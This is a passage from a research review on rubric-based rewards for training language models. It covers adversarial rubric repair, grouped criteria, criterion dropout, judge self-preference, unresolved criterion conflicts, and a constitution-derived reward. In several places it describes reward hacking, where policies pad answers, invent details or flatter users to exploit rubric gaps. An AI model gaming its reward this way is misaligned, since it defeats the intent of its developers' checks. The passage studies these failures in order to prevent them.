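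The method works well for unstated requirements, including those that people discover only by looking at drafts. It can also detect signs of a quality that is hard to describe. If one model wrote note A to Ruth and the other wrote note B, o3-mini might propose the criterion "shows the father in a particular scene". If this criterion had a weight of 3, note B would score 9/11 and note A 8/11. The policy could then learn to invent scenes that never happened, although a later comparison might reveal that too.

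The procedure has two limits. First, new criteria can only come from something in one of the responses, so if every draft is flat, no pair will show what warmth would look like. Second, o3-mini, rather than a person, judges which differences are improvements, so its preferences become part of the reward. Sun and colleagues instead started with responses that people had preferred.

### Attacking the rubric before training

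A developer can also look for gaps in a rubric before the policy exploits them. Qin and colleagues had a model read each rubric and write a bad answer that would score well. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of attack to improve the rubric.

RubricArmor begins with a model-written rubric. An attacker writes a response that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect. The judge must give the response full marks, and another model must confirm that the defect is present and substantially lowers the response's quality. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria remain intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three without an accepted change.

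For example, if a question asks for the capital of France, a rubric that checks only for "Paris" gives full marks to an answer that says Paris is in Asia. The repaired rubric also checks where the answer places Paris.

On nine sets of response pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the preferred response 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the refinement method of Zhang, Wang and colleagues. Removing either half of the attack lowered accuracy. It was 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing a response, and 72.8% when it wrote responses that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect.

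Seven of the nine sets cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code or safety, where a defect is often a definite mistake. The repair added about four points on each of the two chat sets.

Yang and colleagues also trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 real user requests and had GPT-4.1 compare whole responses. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 28.9% before training, 30.2% with unrepaired rubrics and 33.6% with repaired ones. For Qwen3-4B, a stronger policy, the figures were 40.0%, 41.7% and 42.4%, so the repair added less than a percentage point. RubricArmor did best on 13 of the 15 combinations of policy and measure. RubricArmor therefore helps when a model judges responses without a rubric, but the size of the benefit varies.

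Note A earns full marks but reads like a form letter, so it is the sort of response the attacker should produce. If the model that confirms defects doesn't recognise the note as cold, the attack fails and the rubric stays as it is. RubricArmor also requires each criterion to check one requirement that a response can violate while meeting all the others. This makes verdicts clearer, but it also makes the repair less likely to add criteria such as "reads as one piece".

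### How easy items make up for a critical one

A complete list can still reward a bad answer if a response can score well without meeting the most important criterion. Suppose a parent writes that her six-week-old baby has a fever, and the rubric has six criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to take the baby to hospital now | 2 | met | not met |
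| Explains why fever is dangerous at this age | 1 | met | met |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 1 | not met | met |
| Advises on feeding | 1 | not met | met |
| Advises on clothing | 1 | not met | met |
| Describes signs of dehydration | 1 | not met | not met |
| Weighted sum | 7 | 3/7 | 4/7 |

The short answer includes the critical advice to take the baby to hospital. The long answer omits it but still scores higher, because three easy items earn it more points than it loses for the omission, even though the rubric gives that advice double weight.

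*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* studies this kind of compensation in training. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum, then scored its answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria. One set, written separately for each conversation, measures what they call coverage. The other, agreed on by physicians, measures appropriateness, for example whether an emergency referral is clear and not buried in text. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, and the answers became about four times as long. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

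The researchers could detect the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about the size of the change from a harmless paraphrase. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward, because no criterion forbade it.

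### Requiring items to hold together

The proposed repair, ProRubric, divides a rubric into two to five groups, each for a stage of the task, such as deciding how urgent a case is. A response earns a group's combined weight only if it meets all the criteria in that group.

If the first two criteria about the baby form one group and the other four form a second, the short answer still earns 3/7, but the long answer drops from 4/7 to 0. It fails the first group because it never mentions hospital, and the second because it leaves out dehydration.

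Grouping also changes what the policy gains by improving. If $p_i$ is the probability of meeting criterion $i$, $I_k$ is its group and $W_k$ the group's weight, and if the policy meets each criterion independently of the others, then

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in I_k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

Suppose the policy recommends going to the hospital in only 10% of its answers. Under the plain sum, explaining the danger of fever is worth 1/7 each time. In the group, it is worth 3/7 × 0.1, or about 0.04, on average, because it usually comes without the advice that would complete the group. Grouping therefore gives the policy little reward for easy items alone.

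Credit in one group can still make up for failure in another. If the long answer also described dehydration, it would complete the second group and win again, by 4/7 to 3/7. ProRubric therefore gives each group a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit under a stated condition. A clause such as "fails if the answer delays urgent care" would return the long answer's score to 0.

A language model rewrites each group as a paragraph with a failure clause, and the judge gives it one verdict. The researchers compared this method with simpler changes, running training three times for each.

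| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical items given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Combining the same criteria differently recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while larger weights and shorter answers did not help. Implicit aggregation, which gives one overall score, did as well as ProRubric even though it uses no groups or failure clauses, and it also worked with an 8-billion-parameter policy. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results with implicit aggregation.

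However, every repaired reward in the table still leaves the policy far less appropriate than it was before training, which means much of the damage has another cause. The researchers point out that groups still reward added material, and ProRubric's answers were over three times as long as the untrained model's.

Penalizing a model for moving away from the original works better with grouped criteria than with a weighted sum. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the weighted sum. With a stronger penalty, the models trained on either reward ended up close to the untrained model, mostly because the penalty kept them from learning.

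### What rubric-free judges thought of the grouping

The appropriateness measure is also a set of criteria, although physicians wrote them and the policy never trained on them. The researchers also had two models compare whole answers without a rubric. The table shows how often each judge chose the untrained model's answer, excluding ties and verdicts that changed when the order of the answers was reversed.

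| Comparison with the untrained model | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weighted sum | 66% | 94% |
| Medicine, ProRubric | 33% | 80% |
| Science, weighted sum | 1% | 90% |
| Science, ProRubric | 2% | 60% |
| Dialogue, weighted sum | 24% | 45% |
| Writing, weighted sum | 0% | 1% |

In medicine, both judges rate the policy trained with ProRubric above the one trained with a summed reward, but only one rates it above the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote the grouped descriptions, which may have biased its ratings, but GPT-5.6-luna ranks the two trained policies in the same order.

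In science, as with the research plans of Goel and colleagues, the result depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always preferred the policy trained with a weighted sum, while GPT-5.6-luna almost always preferred the untrained model. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored single qualities, it also rated the trained policy's answers as repetitive, but their completeness evidently outweighed their length in its overall choice. A repair that satisfies one model judge may fail with another, which is a good reason to have people judge the answers.

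Writing is the clearest exception to the decline. Both judges nearly always preferred the trained policy, even when it was trained with an ordinary weighted sum. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that a writing policy may work new material into a piece instead of appending it. The judges were told to consider usefulness, relevance, fit to the user and verbosity, so the result doesn't show whether the writing became more sincere, but it is evidence against the idea that rubric training must make creative work worse.

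Grouping can't recover a quality that the list never mentions. Note A meets every criterion in the condolence rubric, so it gets full marks under any grouping. If naming the loss, offering help and recalling a memory formed one group, note B would fall from 6/8 to 1/8, because the missing offer of help would cancel the credit for all three. Groups also express only one kind of dependency, where the items are worth more together. For Tom's farewell card, a group that requires both honesty about the layoffs and a joke gives its highest score to the card Tom likes least.

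### Changing which criteria count

*Rubric Dropout* makes a fixed list of criteria harder to exploit by scoring responses on a random subset of it. At each training step, it removes about 30% to 50% of a prompt's criteria but always keeps at least three. It scores all 16 responses to the prompt on the same reduced list, so their scores remain comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies only one criterion then earns nothing whenever that criterion is removed.

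On average, this doesn't change which responses have an advantage. If $a_i$ is a response's weighted lead over its group on the full list, and each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde a_i] = (1-f)\,a_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\tilde a_i] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

Here $\delta_{k,i}$ is the response's lead on criterion $k$. The signal is noisiest when a response's lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion, and steadier when the response is slightly better on many. The researchers offer this as a reason to expect dropout to help, but don't claim it is a proven mechanism.

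Duplicate criteria in a list weaken the effect of dropout. With $f = 0.5$, two duplicates are removed together only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similarly worded criteria and removes them together, which raises this to half the time.

Late in training, dropout at 50% raised the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Block Dropout added another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. But the best scores during training hardly differed. In science, the ordinary run peaked at 67.5% and the dropout run at 69.8%. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would therefore have been better than continuing the dropout run to the end. Dropout mainly helps when a developer trains for too long. Most settings had only one run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

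Both judges apply written criteria, so the scores could improve even if tone or coherence got worse. The gains were uneven even among the listed qualities. At the end of the medical run, the share of criteria met rose from 31.3% to 44.0% for awareness of context, but only from 35.4% to 35.9% for communication. Dropout adds no criteria, so it can't recover qualities the rubric left out. At most, it could make the policy slower to sacrifice those qualities for easy points.

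In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) adapt the rubric to the policy's mistakes. They start from a judging error they call vacuous credit, where a response gets credit for something it doesn't contain. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted all the content that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of the cases where it had before, and GPT-5.4-mini did in 70%.

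Their judge therefore gives each criterion three scores, for whether the response satisfies it, contains the required content and supports its claims. Only the lowest score counts. After each stage of training, the method gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails, without letting a minor criterion outweigh an essential one. It also rewords vague criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" may become "asks for the patient's location", because the policy had earned credit by remarking that guidelines differ between regions.

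Fan and Yoon allow a revision to the rubric only if it preserves the original requirement and improves agreement with reference judgments. This keeps the rubric from drifting towards whatever the policy already does, but it also stops the method from adding an unstated requirement. They report gains of 6.0 to 20.4 points on PubMedQA, which measures correct answers to medical research questions, and 2.5 to 3.2 points on HealthBench-Hard, which scores responses with a rubric. Neither gain shows whether people would prefer the responses.

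Changing the weights may not be what helps. *Rubric Dropout* tested another method, POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the current responses score differently. POW3R did worse than training on the fixed list, possibly because the policy is learning to exploit those same criteria.

### Keeping a whole-response judgment beside the list

A rubric can include a catch-all item that lets the judge assess qualities the other items miss. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* adds one to every medical checklist, covering whether the response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. This item has the same weight as an average ProRubric group, or between a fifth and a half of the combined weight of the other items.

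With this item, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted sum, from 36.7 to 44.1 under implicit aggregation and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric. Coverage did not fall in the two cases where the study reports it. Adding one broad criterion to an ordinary sum thus recovered almost as much as grouping the original criteria did. Mahmoud and colleagues attributed the decline in quality to incomplete rubrics. This study attributes it to summing the criteria, but its results suggest that both contribute.

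The researchers don't count the catch-all item as part of their method, because it requires nearly what the physicians' criteria check. It also seems to work crudely, mostly by discouraging extra material, and it hardly penalizes answers that omit the crucial advice. On the untrained model's answers, the training judge marked the item unmet 54% of the time. Adding rubric terms to the answers raised this to 82%, but deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57%. A stronger judge reviewed a sample of the failures on the untrained model's answers and considered about half unwarranted.

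Rezaei and colleagues tested adding a fixed set of general requirements, borrowed from Viswanathan and colleagues, to their human-written rubrics. The AlpacaEval win rate fell from 46.4% to 44.4%, but the length-corrected rate rose from 28.0% to 30.3%, and Arena-Hard rose from 52.4% to 53.8%. The added requirements seem to have made the responses less padded. On the length-corrected measure, the result was within 1.2 points of the better version of online criteria and within 0.1 points of the other, with much less effort. Rating responses without any list of criteria did worse than human rubrics on all three measures, so broad judgment seems to work better as a supplement to rubrics than as a replacement.

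A catch-all item in a sum can still be outweighed by enough easy points. Fan and Yoon avoid this by multiplying. If $S$ is the score from the list, after a cap for unsupported claims, and $Q$ is the lowest of three ratings for relevance, coherence and concision, the rubric part of their reward is

$$R = S \cdot \frac{1+Q}{2}$$

A padded answer with $S = 0.8$ and $Q = 0.2$ earns 0.48, while a focused answer with $S = 0.6$ and $Q = 0.9$ earns 0.57. Taking the lowest rating prevents conciseness from making up for incoherence. But the factor never falls below one half, so a completely incoherent response that meets the whole list still ties with a perfectly coherent one that meets half of it.

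Of these repairs, judging the whole response is the most direct way to reward coherence, because the judge can consider order and context. It could also reward sincerity if the instructions included it. Both depend on the judge recognising the quality, and it is doubtful that small judges can, given how many unwarranted failures they gave on the catch-all item. A preference model's score could replace this judgment in the formula and would rely less on named qualities, but it could introduce the model's own biases.

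### What a longer list costs

Adding criteria either requires more calls to the judge or makes its judgments less reliable. The medical rubrics in *Rubric Dropout* average about 30 criteria, and the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, so marking every criterion in a separate call would take about 480 calls per prompt at each training step. The study instead uses one call per response, but Huynh and colleagues found that judges agreed much less with people when the judges had to answer many questions at once. Online elicitation adds eight comparisons per prompt at each training step, and the duplicates must then be removed.

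Long lists can also contradict themselves. One rubric in that study is for a question that a single sentence could answer, about the typical age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common dislocation. Two of the 16 criteria require a brief, direct answer without unrelated detail. Others require a separate section with a particular title, a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two technical synonyms that each appear at least twice. A policy can earn most of the points by ignoring the brevity criteria, and dropping criteria at random won't resolve the conflict.

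Nobody is likely to read all the criteria. The general training set of Rezaei and colleagues has about 15,500 criteria written by people. Three passes through its 1,500 prompts, with about eight new criteria per prompt on each pass, would add some 36,000 more, each used for a single update. A developer could inspect a sample, but there would no longer be one fixed document that defines the reward.

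A better rubric doesn't have to be much longer, though. On one of RubricArmor's benchmarks, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 as accuracy improved, because the repairs mostly replaced weak criteria with more precise ones. This fits Spangher and colleagues' finding that most additional criteria eventually stop improving predictions of what people prefer.

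## Are rubrics easier to audit than preference models?

A main argument for rubrics is that people can read them and object before training starts. *ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026) contrasts opaque preference models with weighted criteria that people can understand and audit. In its system, a language model asks the user a few questions about a task, then writes a rubric from the answers. A user who has just explained what she wants is well placed to notice a mistake in such a short list.

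Auditing a reward can mean reading what it favours, seeing what decides conflicts between its criteria, noticing what is missing, or changing one part and predicting the effect. Rubrics have a clear advantage over preference models for some of these tasks and hardly any for others.

### From a constitution to a reward

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, compares two ways of guiding a model, clear rules and good judgment. Anthropic writes that clear rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to identify, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. People claim much the same advantages for rubrics.

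Anthropic nevertheless generally favours judgment. It says its central aim is for Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", although its constitution also contains some hard constraints, such as never giving serious help with a bioweapons attack. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the constitution's previous version was basically a list of principles, and that Anthropic came to think models also need to understand why certain behaviours matter.

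Anthropic says that publishing Claude's constitution lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours Anthropic intends. But a constitution doesn't specify rewards, so readers can learn from it that Claude shouldn't flatter users, but not how much reward a flattering answer gets in training.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution into a reward that people can read. They had Claude Opus 4.7 go through the document section by section and write 329 items, each with a quotation from the text, a definition, a scoring scale and notes for the judge. One item concerns a user who offers a clever argument for crossing a hard constraint. A response scores 0 if it holds firm, 1 if it wavers, and 2 if it treats the argument as potentially decisive.

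Each item was meant to cover a single behaviour, with a higher score always meaning more of it. An item on political balance was therefore split into one for left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments. With a single item, a response that argued both sides well could get the same score as one that argued neither.

Gaebler and colleagues then had three open models rank several responses to each prompt, with the whole constitution in view. The same models scored the responses on 89 of the items. The other 240 hardly varied in these experiments. If $\phi_i(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ on item $i$, the reward is

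$$r(x,y) = \sum_i \beta_i\, \phi_i(x,y)$$

They chose the weights $\beta_i$ to make the observed rankings as probable as possible, assuming that the model picks response $y$ as the best of the remaining ones with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula used for preference models. The difference is that the score consists of named parts.

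The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Google's Gemma 3 12B, so flattering answers received higher rewards, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy and Gemma was shown the constitution while ranking. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. A preference model trained on Gemma's rankings might have learned the same incentive, but nobody could have found it by reading the model's parameters. This is good evidence that fitting weights to a list of criteria can expose a problem in the data used to fit them.

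An item's name can mislead, though. The first version of the sycophancy item was based on features such as praise. But praise may be deserved, and Gaebler and colleagues warn that penalising it could make a model less warm without making its judgments more independent. In the revised item, the judge removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new response from the model, and checks whether the model's verdict has changed. An auditor who saw only the word "sycophancy" and a negative weight would probably have approved either version.

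Individual weights can also mislead when items often occur together. Suppose sycophancy has a weight of −1 and warmth has a weight of +3, and flattering answers usually score one point higher on both. Flattery then earns a net 2 points, even though the list appears to penalise it. The auditor has to look at scored responses as well as the list to find this out.

### Reading the criteria and checking the verdicts

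Gaebler and colleagues use the same list for every prompt, but many rubric methods use new criteria for each one. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed have about 26 criteria per prompt, or roughly 325,000 across their 12,519 training prompts. Reading each criterion for ten seconds would take about 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time work.

A developer can read a sample of the criteria, which works well for finding common faults. If 1% of the criteria are harmful, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one in a thousand is harmful, the chance drops to 26%, and the full set would contain about 325 harmful criteria. A preference model has no criteria to sample, so even this limited check is an advantage of rubrics.

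The criteria also don't determine how the judge will apply them. Training can exploit a judge's errors, and some of these errors depend on who wrote the response. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve language models write responses and judge one another's. They looked at criteria that a response had failed and calculated

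$$\text{bias ratio} = \frac{\text{share the judge wrongly passes in its own responses}}{\text{share it wrongly passes in unrelated models' responses}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. In one test, each criterion required a program to pass a particular check, so running the program settled whether the criterion was met. Even so, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-OSS-120B, and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 got 97% of verdicts right, so its ratio compares two small error rates. On simple instructions such as "no commas", most ratios were only slightly above 1, and few of the differences were statistically significant.

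On HealthBench, where no program can check the criteria, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with a majority vote of five judges. After correcting for general leniency, they found that GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model overrated its own by nearly 11. The Llama models showed no strong self-preference. The bias was stronger for criteria that describe faults and for topics such as communication, and weaker for criteria about following instructions. This is a concern for tacit intent, because a criterion such as "sounds sincere" leaves a lot to the judge's interpretation.

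Having several judges vote reduced self-preference bias but did not eliminate it. The bias was much milder when judges marked criteria than when they chose between two responses, which favours rubrics. Criteria that a program can verify also made the bias measurable, because every verdict had a right answer. If a preference model gives a response 3.2 points, there is no correct score to compare that with.

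Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but they did not train a policy. Goel and colleagues did train one in a setup where self-preference could arise, with a copy of the original model judging the policy's plans.

### What decides a conflict between criteria

A rubric can define each criterion clearly and still not determine which of two responses is better. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of a visitor who asks how to get to campus. Response A suggests walking or taking the bus and notes that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Response B recommends one option in a few words. The table scores them with two possible sets of weights.

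| Criterion | Response A | Response B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | met | not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | met | not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | not met | met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | not met | met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Score of A | | | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Score of B | | | 0.30 | 0.70 |

If the rubric gives no weights, both sets of weights are compatible with it, so it doesn't determine which response wins. A judge that picks a winner anyway has to favour some criteria over others. Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion when the judge doesn't state the extra premise. The term refers only to the judge's output, not to its internal reasoning.

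They also give a test for whether a rubric supports a verdict. Let $x_k$ be 1 if only A meets criterion $k$, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they are level. Let $W$ be the set of weights that the rubric allows. The rubric supports a verdict for A only if

$$\min_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k > 0$$

The rubric therefore supports A only if A wins under every permitted set of weights. In the travel example, A's lead ranges from −0.40 to 0.40, so the rubric supports neither response.

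To test whether judges respect this limit, Pan and colleagues gave six open models the correct results on five criteria and told them to name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. They also told the models not to invent weights or count which response won more criteria. The models made no mistakes when one response was clearly better or the two were tied. But in 1,345 conflicts, where each response was better on at least one criterion and neither should have been named the winner, the models picked one anyway 9% to 81% of the time.

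The next table includes a second run with the two responses in reverse order.

| Judge, without reasoning | Picked a winner | Chose the same response in both orders | Chose the same position in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 12.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
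| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 13.1% | 57.0% |

The 81% is an outlier, and it mostly reflects a preference for one position. A judge that always picks the first response is unreliable, but it hasn't added a hidden value. The stable choices are better evidence of silent value completion. In all 577 of them, the six models picked the response that met more criteria, although the instructions had banned that rule.

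Reasoning before answering almost eliminated the problem when the rule was explicit. In a separate test covering every possible pattern of results, three models with reasoning enabled made only 2 unsupported choices in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. Pan and colleagues also gave the commercial model GPT-6.1-sol the text of the responses without a rule for settling conflicts. It named a winner in 176 of 400 cases, and in 119 of those (29.8% of all cases) it gave no premise for its choice. With an explicit rule, it named no winners. The two prompts also asked for different output formats, which may account for part of the difference.

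How much this matters for training depends on how the rubric produces a reward. Under explicit aggregation, a formula with public weights settles every conflict between criteria. For example, anyone can work out that under the weights Gunjal and colleagues chose, four optional items at 0.3 outweigh an essential one at 1.0, and object. Implicit aggregation, which gave them their best results, is harder to audit because the judge settles conflicts itself and the rubric doesn't show how.

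Criteria may not conflict very often when they are few and broad. Pan and colleagues analysed 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared chatbots on four qualities and overall. In 78% of the comparisons, one chatbot was better on at least one quality and worse on none. A rubric with 26 narrow criteria probably produces more conflicts.

Stating a trade-off openly also doesn't make it right. When Pan and colleagues allowed any weights between 0.2 and 0.4 for each quality, they could decide another 2.5% of the comparisons. These verdicts disagreed with people's overall choices 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the verdicts that needed no trade-off.

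### Whose reading of the criteria?

Even when a rubric settles every conflict, its result depends on who scores the criteria. In the MultiPref dataset, four people compare the same two responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and say which they prefer overall. Pan and colleagues applied the same rule to each person's own scores and to the average of the other three people's scores. They looked at 2,707 cases where both sets of scores produced a winner and the person had an overall preference.

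The rule contradicted the person's overall preference in 16 cases (0.6%) when it used their own scores, and in 780 cases (28.8%) when it used the average of their peers' scores. Using a single peer's scores gave a similar increase, so averaging wasn't the cause. People evidently applied the same words, "helpful" and "truthful", differently.

The 0.6% figure probably makes stated criteria look too good. Each person gave the separate scores and the overall preference for the same comparison, so a halo effect could have made them agree more closely. The problem behind the rise to 28.8% also affects preference models, because a model trained on the pooled choices of many people has to average over their differences. But readers may assume that a rubric means the same thing to everyone because everyone sees the same words, and they wouldn't assume this of an unexplained score.

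A judge's reported scores can hide such differences. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of responses for which all four people had reported the same conflict between criteria. They told four reasoning models to name a winner only when there was no conflict. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid answers, and Qwen3.8-27B did in 35 of 46. In every case, the verdict followed from the model's own criterion scores, which showed no conflict. An auditor who checked the verdicts only against those scores would have found nothing wrong.

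Pan and colleagues also tried to learn people's trade-offs by taking up to four of each person's earlier choices between responses with conflicting strengths and looking for weights that fitted them all. They found no such weights for 2 of the 80 people. For the others, the weights decided some additional comparisons, but 16 of the 106 new verdicts that could be checked against a clear preference were wrong. Some of these people may have been judging combinations of qualities that no fixed weights can express, as Tom did with his farewell card.

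### Noticing what is missing

None of these checks would reveal what is wrong with the condolence rubric. Ruth prefers note B, but note A meets every criterion that note B meets and also offers help, so it wins under any positive weights, and the rubric fully supports that verdict.

A written list makes such an omission visible, as advocates of rubrics can point out, but only to a reader who already suspects that something is missing. Someone worried about stock phrases can check the four criteria and find that none mentions them. A reader without that worry has no reason to look for the omission, because the four criteria are sensible and the total adds up.

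It is also harder to list an answer's possible faults than what it should contain, as Mahmoud and colleagues point out. A rubric can name the facts and warnings that a medical answer should include, but it can hardly name every way the answer could be misleading, bloated or overconfident. An auditor reading the rubric may therefore notice a fact it omits more easily than a fault it omits.

Some omissions show up in the overall composition of a set of rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, found heavy weight on presence-based criteria. A developer could find such an imbalance before training, without reading every item, by having a language model classify the criteria. But somebody has to think of the right categories, because a count by medical topic would not have revealed this imbalance.

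A rubric is also easier to audit when it is based on a source document. Each item in the rubric by Gaebler and colleagues quotes the constitution, so an auditor can look for passages that have no item, though this won't reveal anything missing from both the constitution and the rubric. Gaebler and colleagues also explain why they left some behaviours out. For example, they dropped deliberate underperformance because a single response doesn't show what the model could have done.

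Gaebler and colleagues left 240 items inactive, which creates a less obvious gap. Those behaviours hardly varied among the responses they collected, so scoring them would have meant extra work for little information. But during reinforcement learning, a policy may start doing things that were rare before training. An inactive item would not penalise this, although a reader of the full list might assume that it did.

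Leaving something out of a rubric can also be useful. Gaebler and colleagues tested this with job recommendations, where a model chose between a job held mostly by women and one held mostly by men. Only the name and pronouns in the person's description varied. They corrupted the preference data by switching a growing share of the choices to the stereotypical job. As that share grew, language models trained on responses that preference models had selected made more stereotypical recommendations, and the bias carried over to film recommendations. With the rubric reward, the share of stereotypical recommendations changed little.

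The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their gender, but none about which job a woman or a man should get. So no weight can directly reward stereotyped job choices, although weights on correlated items could still do so indirectly. The comparison also somewhat favoured the rubric, because Gaebler and colleagues fitted its weights to 800 rankings, only 200 of which came from the corrupted job data, but fine-tuned the preference models on the job data alone. The uncorrupted rankings may explain part of the rubric's stability.

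The same mechanism would exclude sincerity if no rubric item correlated with it. Even if people consistently preferred sincere notes, fitting the weights to their choices could not make the reward favor sincerity. Restricting a reward to named qualities excludes both unwanted influences and qualities people want but didn't list, so whether the restriction helps depends on which of these the preference data contain.

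### Changing one thing at a time

A developer who finds a fault in a rubric can change one weight. Gaebler and colleagues point out that changing a preference model's priorities generally means collecting new judgments. But changing a rubric's weight is useful only if the model trained on the rubric then behaves as expected.

The first of three tested changes raised the weight on right-leaning arguments and lowered the weight on left-leaning ones by the same amount. All three models then gave more conservative answers to political questions, including on topics held out of training, such as abortion and guns. Raising and lowering these weights moved the models across a range comparable to the differences among existing language models.

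The second change gave more weight to helpfulness on harmful requests, and the models became both more helpful and more harmful. This is expected, because Gaebler and colleagues had chosen prompts for which the more helpful of two existing answers was the less safe one. A developer can use the weight to choose a balance between helpfulness and safety, but can't use it to remove the trade-off.

In the sycophancy test, the models rated the same poem or mathematical solution after the user had said that they liked or disliked it. Before the penalty on sycophancy was strengthened, the models gave higher ratings when the user liked the work. The stronger penalty greatly reduced this difference for all three models, and it also worked for arguments, a type of text not used in training. The penalty also covered disagreeing with users just to seem independent, so the models couldn't avoid it by contradicting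 everyone. The user's opinion still affected the ratings somewhat, partly because the judges scored sycophancy imprecisely.

Changing one weight left other measured behaviour mostly unchanged. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, and scores on a general knowledge test stayed broadly stable. However, increasing the weight on helpfulness made some models' answers more liberal, especially Gemma's when the political weights strongly favoured conservative arguments.

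These results are encouraging, but the training method made predictable changes more likely. Gaebler and colleagues prepared a fixed set of candidate responses to each prompt, picked the one with the highest reward, and trained the model to imitate it, rather than using reinforcement learning. For the political questions, the set included replies written to argue each side with a specified strength. Raising the conservative weight therefore put more conservative replies into the training data, and the model could not earn reward by producing some other kind of reply.

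Under reinforcement learning, a policy could find easier ways to raise the same score. Gaebler and colleagues call this an open question and warn that training may change any behaviour missing from the list. Huang and colleagues did find such side effects under reinforcement learning, in the form of a seesaw effect where rewarding some qualities harmed others. Gaebler and colleagues also trained each setting only once. Their evidence is good for using a readable reward to choose among existing responses, but much weaker for predicting what a policy will learn when trained to maximise that reward.

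### Inspecting a preference model

A preference model can carry information that no list contains, such as a community's sense of what is original. That sense may be part of what Spangher and colleagues' criteria missed. But nobody has written this information down, so an auditor can't read the model to find out what it learned.

Some preference models, however, have named parts that can be inspected. ArmoRM, which Masters and colleagues mention and Viswanathan and colleagues compared with checklists, builds its score from components such as helpfulness and humour. Other methods describe a trained model's preferences in words or search it automatically for biases. Movva and colleagues derived 32 feature descriptions from preference data. A developer can read these in a few minutes, whereas reading 325,000 criteria would take months. But the features leave about a third of a preference model's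 improvement over chance unexplained.

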